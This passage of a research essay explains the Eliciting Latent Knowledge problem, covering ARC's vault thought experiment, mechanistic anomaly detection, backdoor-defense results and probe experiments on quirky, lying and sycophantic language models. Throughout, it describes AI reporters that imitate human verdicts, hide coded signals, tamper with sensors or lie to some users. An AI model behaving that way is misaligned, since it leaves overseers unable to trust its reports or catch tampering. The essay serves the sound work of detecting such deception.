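A bad reporter can set aside one part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human in the usual way. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of the requested scenario and simulates a human who has seen the video and is answering questions about that scenario. The smallest change that produces the requested answer is then to write the request into the signal, so the search for a small change selects that change. Twenty yes-or-no values can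 identify any one of a million requests, while moving a diamond in a detailed model of the room could require changing far more values. The answers that follow are plausible because the simulated human makes them up to fit the request.

The weakness comes from using the reporter's own answers to define the change. The developers wanted to alter the predictor's representation of the thief, but they could only check that the reporter's answers indicated a thief.

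Demski had found much the same counterexample himself. He observed in *ELK Thought Dump* that such a reporter would look suspicious because it reads the same place whatever the question, and wondered whether this could repair the proposal. Penalizing such a reporter for this might work against a crude version, but the reporter could spread its notes over different places for different questions.

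Tom McGrath, who has studied how the game-playing system AlphaZero encodes human concepts, thought that work on ELK often reinvented existing methods, including causal interchange interventions. In these interventions, researchers swap internal values to test causal abstraction. The swapped values come from an ordinary run of the predictor, so the reporter can't put information in them for its own later use. But to decide which values to swap, the researchers need some idea of where the predictor represents the diamond.

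## Ability and explanation: being right for the normal reason

We can ask why an answer is right without finding where the predictor represents the diamond. Virtue epistemologists ask the same question about beliefs, and hold that people know something only if they are right because of an ability, such as good eyesight or careful reasoning. Sosa compares believing to archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it comes from the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa identifies the most basic kind of knowledge with apt belief.

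Whether a performance is apt depends on the task. The trainers reward the simulator for matching human labels, while the owner wants to know where the diamond is.

| Task | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human verdict | Apt | Apt | Apt | Apt |
| Say whether the diamond is in the room | Apt | Apt | Skilled but inaccurate | Accurate and skilled, but not apt |

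On the owner's task, the simulator's answers are apt in states 1 and 2, where it reasons well from the footage of a working camera. In state 4 it reasons just as well, but its answer is not apt, because it is true only because the inner door held. Unlike safety, aptness excludes this answer however strong the door is. But every answer the simulator gives in training is apt, so requiring aptness cannot favour the translator during training.

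Sosa accepts that Henry's belief about the barn is apt, and so that Henry knows, at least in the basic sense. Pritchard thinks Henry doesn't know, so he combines an ability condition with safety. On his view, a person knows something only if the belief is safe and the person's cognitive ability deserves a significant share of the credit for its being safely true. Henry sees the barn through his own ability, but his belief is unsafe. Pritchard uses the case of Temp to show that a belief can also be safe without the person's ability deserving that credit.

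### A thermometer with a hidden helper

Temp's broken thermometer is always right because a hidden helper adjusts the heating to match it. Temp's belief about the temperature is safe, since he could not easily be wrong, but the helper deserves the credit. If the inner door in State 4 is practically unbreakable, the simulator's "yes" is also safe, but because of the door rather than the simulator's ability. The answer therefore meets the safety condition but fails Pritchard's ability condition.

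The trainers resemble the helper because they choose cases in which the facts match the human verdict, but the comparison fails at the level of a single case. Temp's thermometer never responds to the temperature. In training, however, the footage depends on the diamond and the verdict depends on the footage, so a visible theft changes the simulator's answer. The simulator has a real but limited ability, and the trainers' choice of cases hides the limits, much as demonstrating a thermometer only in mild weather would hide the fact that it sticks above 30 degrees.

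The comparison also fails once the vault is in use. Temp's helper changes the room to match the thermometer, but the vault's search looks for plans that produce good footage, and those plans may change only the footage. That would be like holding a match to the thermometer when asked to warm the room.

In state 1, the owner relies on the predictor's skill at forecasting footage and on the simulator's reproduction of a person's skill at interpreting it. A person can gain knowledge by relying on someone else's competence. In an example from Lackey, a visitor who has just arrived in Chicago asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower and gets perfect directions. The visitor now knows where the tower is, although the passer-by's knowledge of the city explains most of the success. Pritchard can accept this, because he requires only that the person's own ability contribute significantly to the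 success. By that standard, the owner may know in state 1 that the diamond is there.

For ELK, it matters which competence is responsible for a success. The predictor's ability to track the diamond helps the simulator in state 1 only by making the footage accurate, and the owner could have watched the footage without a reporter. In state 3 the predictor tracks the diamond just as well, but the simulator is wrong. The translator succeeds in all four states because of the predictor's ability, so it is apt at ELK's task. To use this as a test, a developer would need a way to work out what a success is "because of", and a computer can't apply the everyday sense of that phrase.

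### Consistent for different reasons

Christiano and colleagues suggested something similar in 2021, and it was probably the approach that excited them most. They wanted to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other.

People expect the world to follow certain patterns. For example, if the diamond is in the room after ten minutes, it will probably still be there after eleven. Both reporters give answers that follow this pattern, but for different reasons. The translator reports what the predictor represents, which is a world in which diamonds tend to stay where they are. The simulator reproduces the reasoning of a person trying to make sense of the footage, and people explain what they see with stories in which diamonds stay where they are.

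A reason, in this sense, is roughly a way to verify that the answers follow the pattern. One could run the whole model on many inputs and check, but there may be a much shorter way. If one neuron represents that the diamond is in the room at ten minutes and another that it is there at eleven minutes, a large enough weight between them could explain the pattern.

One of their ideas was to treat the reason as evidence that the predictor and the human are modelling the same reality and that the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. Suppose that only one candidate reporter in a million does this, and that a correct reporter is ten million times as likely as a random one to be consistent for the reason the developers have found. The odds that this reporter is correct are then about ten to one. The simulator searches for stories that fit together, so its answers would be about equally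 likely to be consistent whether or not it matched up the right parts. Its consistency therefore leaves the odds at about one in a million. Similarly, a witness who has rehearsed his story deserves little extra trust for telling it consistently.

This might also catch a reporter that fakes the right correlations, since the reason for its consistency would be what it expects the trainers to check. But Christiano and colleagues called the idea vague and could not yet say exactly what a reason was or how to train on one.

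### Does the diamond appear for the normal reason?

A year later this had become ARC's main approach, in a form that needs no reporter at all. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) asks why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond. The method has four steps:

1. Collect cases in which the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that forecast in these cases.
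3. When a new plan leads to a forecast of a diamond, test whether the same explanation covers it.
4. If it does not, treat the plan as unsafe.

The explanation has to be mechanistic, meaning it starts from the model's weights and the kinds of input the model receives. It isn't enough to say that the model forecasts a diamond because training rewarded accurate forecasts, since that is equally true when the camera is showing a false picture. A mechanistic explanation might be that the predictor represents a stable arrangement of atoms, and that light reflecting off those atoms produces the same image from one frame to the next.

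Suppose that a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation no longer applies. ARC thinks it wouldn't apply even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, but here someone carefully planned an enormous disturbance to leave everything looking the same.

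In the four-state vault, the method accepts state 1 and flags states 3 and 4. State 2 doesn't arise, because the screen shows no diamond. The owner may lose a good plan in state 4, but will not mistake the lucky escape for a success. In Sosa's terms, the method checks whether the footage is apt, meaning that it shows a diamond because a working camera is filming one. The method judges only the predicted appearance, so there are no answers for a human simulator to imitate. But the owner learns only that something unusual is responsible for the footage, and cannot ask what it is.

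Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs or unusual internal values. But an input can look unusual even when the model produces its forecast in the normal way, or look ordinary when it doesn't. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that naive outlier detection gives every direction in the space of internal values equal weight, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. The speaker proposes instead finding the features that explain why the model does well, such as the product of three internal values, and looking for outliers among those.

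### When there are many reasons

A real explanation will have many parts, none of them labelled good or bad. The trusted set may also include a few cases of tampering. ARC proposes checking which parts of the explanation are unnecessary.

Suppose that an undisturbed diamond accounts for 99.9 percent of the appearances in the trusted set, a foiled theft for 0.09 percent, and tampering that the trainers missed for 0.01 percent. The developers don't know these shares, but they are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.05 percent, so they allow any reduced explanation that still accounts for at least 99.95 percent of the appearances. An explanation that leaves out tampering still accounts for 99.99 percent, so it is allowed. Because it doesn't cover a new case of tampering, that case is flagged. An explanation that leaves out foiled thefts accounts for only 99.91 percent, so it isn't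 allowed, and a new foiled theft passes.

This approach can raise some false alarms. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep objects in place, each accounts for only a billionth of the appearances, and with a threshold of one in a billion, any of them could be left out. ARC considers this manageable. The developers could lower the threshold, or ask the AI for a range of plans that use the various mechanisms about as often as the trusted cases did.

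The problem would be more serious if the parts of an explanation could be chosen freely. Every new case has some rare feature, such as a particular combination of internal values. One could then split any explanation into "the feature is absent and the diamond stays put" and "the feature is present and the diamond stays put", drop the second part, and flag every new case. ARC hopes to prevent this by starting from a single explanation and allowing only the parts that explanation already contains. If the explanation never mentions the feature, one can't use the feature to split it.

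The opposite danger is that the explanation covers too much. In the comments on Christiano's forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Ramana Kumar imagined a predictor whose circuits only approximate the human idea that objects persist. The circuits work in training, but a robber finds a case in which they still predict that the diamond is there after it has gone. The same explanation would cover both the accurate footage and the theft. Christiano replied that this is harmless as long as some other good explanation covers the training cases but not the new one. He tentatively thought Kumar's situation was impossible and asked for a concrete example.

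Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still covers its forecast, and he thought those requirements conflict. The complaint is fair if the only test for what the predictor knows is whether the explanation changes. A counterexample would be easier to find in a system simple enough for everyone to agree on what happened.

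### Two gliders that look like one

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes such a system. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its cell is alive. Scientists who see only the sensor readings notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A. In ARC's illustrative figures, each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were independent, the sequence of A firing and then B firing 100 steps later would start on 0.0001 percent of steps, but it starts on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often.

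The scientists train a model to reproduce the readings, and the model turns out to simulate the whole grid. To explain the pattern, ARC treats cells as independent unless there is a reason not to. On that assumption alone, A and B are unrelated. Adding the fact that about 0.004 percent of places start with a glider improves the explanation. A glider on the right diagonal with a clear path will pass A and reach B 100 steps later. The estimated rate of the pattern is then about 0.004 percent of steps, forty times the first estimate but still less than half the observed rate.

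Two separate gliders can produce exactly the same readings:

| Step | One glider | Two gliders |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | The glider passes A | The first glider passes A |
| 340 | The glider is 10 cells past A | The first glider has broken up on some debris |
| 400 | The same glider passes B | A second glider passes B |
| Readings | A at 300, B at 400 | A at 300, B at 400 |

The explanation has two parts: a glider appears on the diagonal, and nothing gets in its way. A computer can test a new case by checking whether both parts are true in the model's grid. With two gliders, the second part is false, so the normal explanation doesn't cover the readings. The scientists don't need to know what a glider is, because the explanation already points to the relevant cells.

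The two-glider case is also close to a Gettier case. Someone who saw A fire and concluded that a glider would pass B 100 steps later would have good evidence, but would be right only because another glider happened to arrive at that moment. If sensors firing independently produce the pattern on 0.0001 percent of steps, about one in a hundred occurrences of the pattern is a coincidence.

An agent that chooses actions can bring about on purpose what would otherwise be a coincidence. ARC proposes an experiment in which an agent can send gliders in from the edge of a grid. If the developers judge it only by the sensors, it can do well by timing two gliders correctly. The developers want it to clear the debris and send one glider all the way. ARC expects an ordinary trained classifier to work in this setting, because there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn. The experiment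 would test whether explanations can distinguish the two cases without labelled examples of the two-glider fake.

### Good plans that work for unusual reasons

A new and better way of protecting the diamond is also unusual. Suppose that nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If the AI then stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond appears on camera for a reason that was absent from training. The method may flag this defence just as it would flag a false picture. The same problem arises in the Game of Life with a glider gun, a pattern that emits one glider after another. Its gliders are real, but in the explanation from training, gliders form by chance at the start.

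The forum commenter Vaniver argued that this would be the typical important case. If we ask an AI to cure a cancer that nobody can cure, there are no past cures to serve as the normal reason. Christiano answered that we want the patient to *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy, but we don't need them to *stay* healthy for the normal reason. The difficulty is making an explanation stop at the patient's health and ignore how it came about.

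ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A safe diamond causes good readings on both, whether it is safe because the night was quiet or because a clever defence worked. A robber who tampers with both sensors also produces good readings, but a safe diamond is not their common cause.

The revised test checks whether an explanation can cover the correlation between the sensors in training, and each sensor's reading in the new case, without also covering the correlation in the new case. No explanation can do this for a clever defence. It must include the fact that a safe diamond makes both readings good, to cover the training cases, and the fact that the defence made the diamond safe, to cover the new readings. Together these facts explain why the readings agree, so the test accepts the defence. The test flags tampering because an explanation can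 include, as separate facts, that the robber altered the camera and that the robber altered the plate, without using tampering to explain any correlation between them.

This depends on dividing an explanation in just the right way, and ARC was not sure that would work. It is not even clear what a correlation means in a single case.

How far back the normal reason should reach is partly a choice. ARC would accept a strawberry that a robot picked in a field, but not a copy that a machine assembled atom by atom. The copy has all the properties of a strawberry, but they occur together because of the machine, not the plant's ancestry. Christiano first thought that rejecting the copy was a mistake, but later decided it was right. If he asked an AI to take him somewhere, he would not want it to kill him and create a perfect copy at the destination. But a hungry person might be happy with the copied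 strawberry, so the right standard seems to depend on what the owner wants to protect.

### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

The approach assumes that a computer can efficiently tell one mechanism from another. The most serious objection is that this may be impossible in some cases, even when the mechanisms are completely different. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the problem with prime numbers.

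The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without finding its factors. Choose a whole number a smaller than n, and let n pass if

aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n.

Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for most choices of a. For example, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails with a = 2. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

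A number passes for every a if no prime divides it twice and, for each prime p that divides it, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially. Its only prime factor is itself, so p − 1 and n − 1 are the same number. For 561, n − 1 is 560, and the condition holds because of three separate divisions that happen to come out exactly:

- 560 ÷ (3 − 1) = 280
- 560 ÷ (11 − 1) = 56
- 560 ÷ (17 − 1) = 35

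Up to 1,000 there are 168 primes and one Carmichael number, so a number picked at random from those that pass the Fermat test for every a is almost certainly prime. But a search can still select the exceptions. Suppose we search for a number above 3 that passes for every a and is divisible by 3. No prime fits, and the smallest number that does is 561. Likewise, if plans that protect the diamond in the vault are rarer than plans that fake the footage, a search for plans that produce good footage will tend to find fakes, even if fakes were almost unknown in training.

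The Rabin–Miller test solves this problem for primes by repeatedly halving the exponent and checking the remainders. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ or 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, whose square also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 is composite. With randomly chosen bases in place of 2, the test detects any composite number with high probability.

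Primes and Carmichael numbers can therefore be told apart, and in 2022 Christiano knew of no distinct mechanisms that could not be. He did not find this very reassuring, because the claim that all distinct mechanisms can be told apart would apply to number theory, physics simulations and neural networks alike, and counterexamples are hard to look for without a precise definition of "distinct". He guessed there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

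Even if a distinguishing test exists, training may not find it. The Rabin–Miller test is more complicated than the Fermat test, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from one to the other. An efficient test without the Fermat test's blind spot came only in the 1970s, long after the Fermat test itself. Similarly, a predictor could learn a computation that works for both real and fake diamonds, while training fails to find the one that tells them apart.

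This would be a problem for far more than anomaly detection. Most proposals for ELK try to give an honest reporter a lower loss than a dishonest one, but gradient descent cannot learn honest answers if no efficient computation produces them. The direct translator would then take too long to run. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. ARC acknowledges that such a predictor arguably would not know whether the diamond was there, and that one might therefore say ELK had not failed, but the owner would still lose the diamond.

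ARC sketched some alternatives. Developers could make the sensors so secure that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond. They could make accidental tampering impossible, and then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the system that proposes the plans. Or they could try to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, and check that theirs does. The 20 percent estimate was therefore not the chance of solving ELK.

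### From anomaly detection to estimation

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proved results about a related problem. An attacker changes a function so that it gives a different output on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, while hardly changing it elsewhere. A defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which. For small decision trees and evenly distributed inputs, the defender can do this in the time it takes to run the tree once. For general circuits, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

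The negative result does not settle the question of 2022. An efficient test exists, because someone who knew the trigger could recognise it immediately, but the attacker has scrambled the circuit so that the defender cannot find the test. Christiano had already separated the existence of a test from the problem of finding it in the forum discussion. He pointed out that a scrambled circuit with two mechanisms always has a distinguishing test, which is to unscramble it and look. However, a test that nobody can find is little help to the vault's owner.

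ARC has since changed its priorities. Its goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025) is to understand a neural network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. According to the post, this goal is more concrete than ARC's earlier ones and led to the fastest progress the author had seen there since 2022.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's personal view, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is mostly set aside for now. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic about it, but he cannot say how it would work, and nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The question to which Christiano gave 20 percent is therefore still unanswered and has no precise statement.

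ARC's current plan is to use facts about a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, and then to train the model until the estimate is low enough. A developer would not have to wait for a catastrophe to show up in testing. ARC can estimate the average output of some simple networks with typical random weights more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. But a trained network has structure that such estimates miss, and ARC does not yet fully understand how to find and use that structure in any non-trivial case.

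Scrambling remains a threat to this plan. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so well that nobody can efficiently tell the result from a scrambled version of any other program with the same length and outputs. If a network's weights hid its workings this way, studying the trained network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Someone who saw the two mechanisms develop would not need to unscramble them afterwards.

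## What experiments on language models show

The arguments so far mostly concern what training could produce, but experiments can show what it does produce in particular language models. An experiment comparable to the vault case needs a fact in place of the diamond's presence, someone's judgement of that fact in place of the human verdict, and training cases in which the two match. The researchers then test the reporter on cases where they differ, to see whether its answers follow the fact or the judgement.

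Scoring those cases requires labels that are correct where the judgement is wrong, and the vault's owner has none. Most researchers get such labels by creating the difference themselves, for example by training a model to answer wrongly on cue. A method that works on such a model detects a difference that was put there deliberately, and one that arose by itself during training might be harder to find.

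The reporter in most of these experiments is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A typical probe takes the activations a₁, …, aₙ from one layer and computes

score = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the model unchanged. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every false case above every true one gives 0.

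### A vault written in code

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a literal version of the vault out of short Python programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, and then a protector and a robber act on it. Three measurements then record the shine of the shiniest item, the hardness of the hardest item, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and always lists a diamond, and the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. All three measurements are positive even though the vault contains no diamond.

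The three measurements stand in for the human's verdict. They match the truth in 5,000 trusted programs, which use only simple actions that never make all three positive when the diamond is gone. Another 20,000 programs also use harder actions. All three measurements are positive in half of these programs, with the diamond present in 40 percent of the 20,000 and gone in 10 percent. The detection methods are given the measurements for these programs but not the true labels.

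Roger and colleagues score a method on pairs of cases, one with a real diamond and one with a fake. Every measurement is positive in both cases, so a reporter that used only the measurements would get an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. This scoring is a statistical form of the same-verdict test.

One of their methods trains a probe to recognise botched tampering, where the measurements disagree with each other, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. Another removes from the activations the direction that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted programs. This is meant to stop the probe from using the verdict at all, in line with the causal condition. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault, but how good they are is less clear. According to the paper's text, none comes close to a probe trained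 on the true labels, but according to its summary table, all four do.

The methods did worse on the more realistic task of judging whether a program that passes all its tests is correct. For instance, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method made much progress, partly because the models were weak. They struggled even to predict the test results.

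The benchmark has its own version of state 4, in which the diamond is present but a measurement would have been positive without it. These cases made up half of the generated data, but Roger and colleagues left them out of the final test. A detector of diamonds would accept them and a detector of tampering would reject them, yet either detector would remove the incentive to tamper. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method catches state 3, but not whether it would accept a measurement that is correct only by luck.

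### Alice's answers and Bob's

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the question and to follow a faulty rule when the name is "Bob". With "Bob" in the question, a model asked whether a city is the capital of its region says yes if the city is the region's largest. For addition problems, it accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high. They trained each of eight base models on twelve sets of questions separately, producing 96 "quirky" models.

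Here the correct answer corresponds to the diamond, and the model's output corresponds to the verdict. The two match on Alice's questions, so a probe trained on those could learn to report either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. In the hardest test, the probe is trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on that test. For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels got 0.53, and one trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions got 0.87. Mallen and colleagues express the result as the share of this gap that the probe recovers:

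(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.75

When the probes did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best one recovered 89 percent. These probes mostly pass a test of sensitivity to the model's representation, because they kept tracking the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. They also recovered a larger share in more capable base models, which is encouraging for ELK.

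Probes on middle layers usually reported the correct answer, whereas probes on later layers sometimes copied the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95 percent of the best layer's margin over 0.5, judging only by questions like those in training. This rule resembles ARC's proposal to penalise reporters that read values the predictor computes late, and it needs no labels for Bob's questions. But Bob's rules are short formulas unrelated to what a viewer will believe, and nothing in these models corresponds to the careful robber who defeats ARC's proposal.

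### Correct answers by the wrong rule

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple version of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the pattern of internal values on Alice's easy questions and flagged questions where the values were far from it. With the best features, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

A detector could have done this just by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted questions. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tried many kinds of detector. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC and the best detector's AUROC for some of the tasks.

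| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Does the city have over 30,000 people? | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Is the review positive? | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

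The detectors did very well on arithmetic, but on Llama most of the other results are close to chance. Some of those failures are weak evidence against the detectors. Llama had not learned to treat the two roles differently on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was nothing to detect. On the science questions, more than 99 percent of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and more than 99 percent were "false" in the hard set, so even Alice's hard questions looked unusual. The city-size questions had a similar imbalance. The detectors failed most clearly on the reviews, where both models had learned Bob's rule but the average detector still could not find it. The "best" columns are optimistic, since picking the best detector requires the true labels.

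Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer, much as the simulator does in state 4. Johnston and colleagues report that one of the best detectors for Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.86 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.84 where they disagree. It therefore flagged Bob's lucky successes about as readily as his mistakes, as a test for the normal reason should. But a detector that reacted to the names would do the same. Using more names made detection harder on nearly every task, which suggests that the names had been helping the detectors.

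A model's actions can also succeed when its explanation for them is wrong. In experiments by Chacón Sartori, a language model tried to make programs run faster by changing compiler settings, and it produced an explanation of why each change should work. It had only a few rough measurements of the processor's activity. Its changes helped 72 percent of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41 percent of the time. For one program, it proposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 percent.

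The true cause of the improvement corresponds to the diamond, and the model's explanation corresponds to the report. Nothing corresponds to the training, because Chacón Sartori used existing models without training them further. He says the successes are, in Sosa's terms, accurate but not apt.

That verdict is only partly convincing. He also suggests that the actions succeed because the model learned from decades of good advice about compilers. If so, the model is skilled at choosing settings but bad at explaining its choices, and an action may be apt even though the explanation is false. The scoring is also rough, because it counts a correct explanation as wrong if its effect is too small to measure.

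The pattern reversed when the same model tuned the training of a small neural network and could see most of what mattered. Its explanations were right 90 percent of the time, and its actions helped 60 percent of the time. The cause of the reversal is uncertain because the two tasks differ in many ways besides how much the model can see. Even so, an owner can't take a good outcome as confirmation of the explanation that came with it.

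### Probes that find someone's opinion

Probes trained on labels inherit the problem that labels cannot cover the hard cases. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that seemed to avoid it, called contrast-consistent search. It shows the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

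(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from answering 50 percent to everything. The hope was that truth has this structure and few other features in a language model do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for every yes-or-no feature of a question, some probe has zero loss under contrast-consistent search. The loss is [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe assigns to the answers "yes" and "no". Let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is zero. A probe that reported whether the question contained the word "banana" would therefore have zero loss too.

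They then tested what such probes learn in practice, using film reviews. The review's real sentiment stood in for the diamond, and a character called Alice stood in for the judge. The text described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Her opinion was random, so even in training it did not reliably match the truth. Probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. In a subtler version, the text described Alice's general outlook without giving her answer. On the questions where her outlook mattered, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

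This result is a reason for caution about consistency tests, because an opinion about the diamond can be as consistent as the truth about it. ARC's proposals, however, check many more rules than the single, very simple one used here. Mallen and colleagues found that the same method recovered 54 percent of the gap when they trained it only on Alice's easy questions, but 15 percent when they trained it on all the data. It therefore still benefited from someone choosing cases in which the model could be trusted.

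Later work suggests that models can represent truth and opinion separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared two probes on models playing characters from other periods. One probe distinguished true statements from false ones, and the other distinguished falsehoods that people of the time believed from those they did not. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. Such a separation would help in the vault example, because a translator needs the model's representation of the diamond to be separate from its representation of what people think. The paper warns, though, that its truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

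Separate values do not help if the probe does not reliably detect either one when a model is trying to please someone. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama models science and mathematics questions, first neutrally and then with the user claiming to be an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. The model's first answer corresponds to the diamond, and the user's opinion corresponds to the verdict. They trained the probe on plain true and false statements, with no user to please.

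Probes trained on those statements had an AUROC above 0.95 on similar statements but only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on every kind of case did well on all of them, so the information was in the activations, but finding it required labelled examples of sycophancy. Chat training also made the lies harder to detect. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

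*Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and trains a probe on the activations at its yes-or-no reply. Across the models tested, the probes had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest messages) of 0.82. Asking whether the message was truthful or honest instead gave a median of 0.79. These probes are useful, but they miss too many lies for an owner who needs to approve billions of plans.

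### Identical labels, opposite answers

What a probe detects depends heavily on the examples it was trained on. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on 129,776 responses, and another on just two, which answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" and "no".

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how far this can mislead. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A speaker then introduces themselves as an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model earns a reward for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The secret bit corresponds to whether the diamond is there, and the rewarded answer corresponds to the human verdict. With allies, the two always match, as the truth and the human verdict do in states 1 and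 2.

Training a probe on allies to report the truth is therefore exactly the same procedure as training it to report the prescribed answer. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Experiments can test whether the probe follows the truth or the prescribed answer. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that lied to rivals every time, probes trained on allies and applied to the final layer scored 0.006 for the truth, averaged over three training runs. They had learned the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had erased or hidden the truth.

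As in the experiments with Alice and Bob, the results depended on the layer, and probes trained on allies could also reach 1.000 at earlier layers. Results at the final layer also differed between models. Two other models had learned to give all rivals the same answer, whatever the bit was, and probes trained on allies at the final layer of these models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

A test with Llama 3.1 comes closest to reproducing the two reporters in ARC's vault example. Jayabahu trained one probe on a standard prompt and another on a variant, using only ally questions for both. Both probes answered all of the variant's ally questions correctly, but on its rival questions one scored 0.986 against the truth and the other 0.080. ARC had described such a pair only as a possibility.

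The remedy was to train probes on rivals too, which means supplying the labels that the same-verdict test needs. Jayabahu acknowledges that a developer whose model has not yet been caught lying may have no such labels. The probes trained on rivals also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the rivals.

A more basic doubt is that a probe may only be reading a copy of the secret bit, since the prompt states it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which suggests they were reading something the model had computed. However, none of the models lied reliably in that version.

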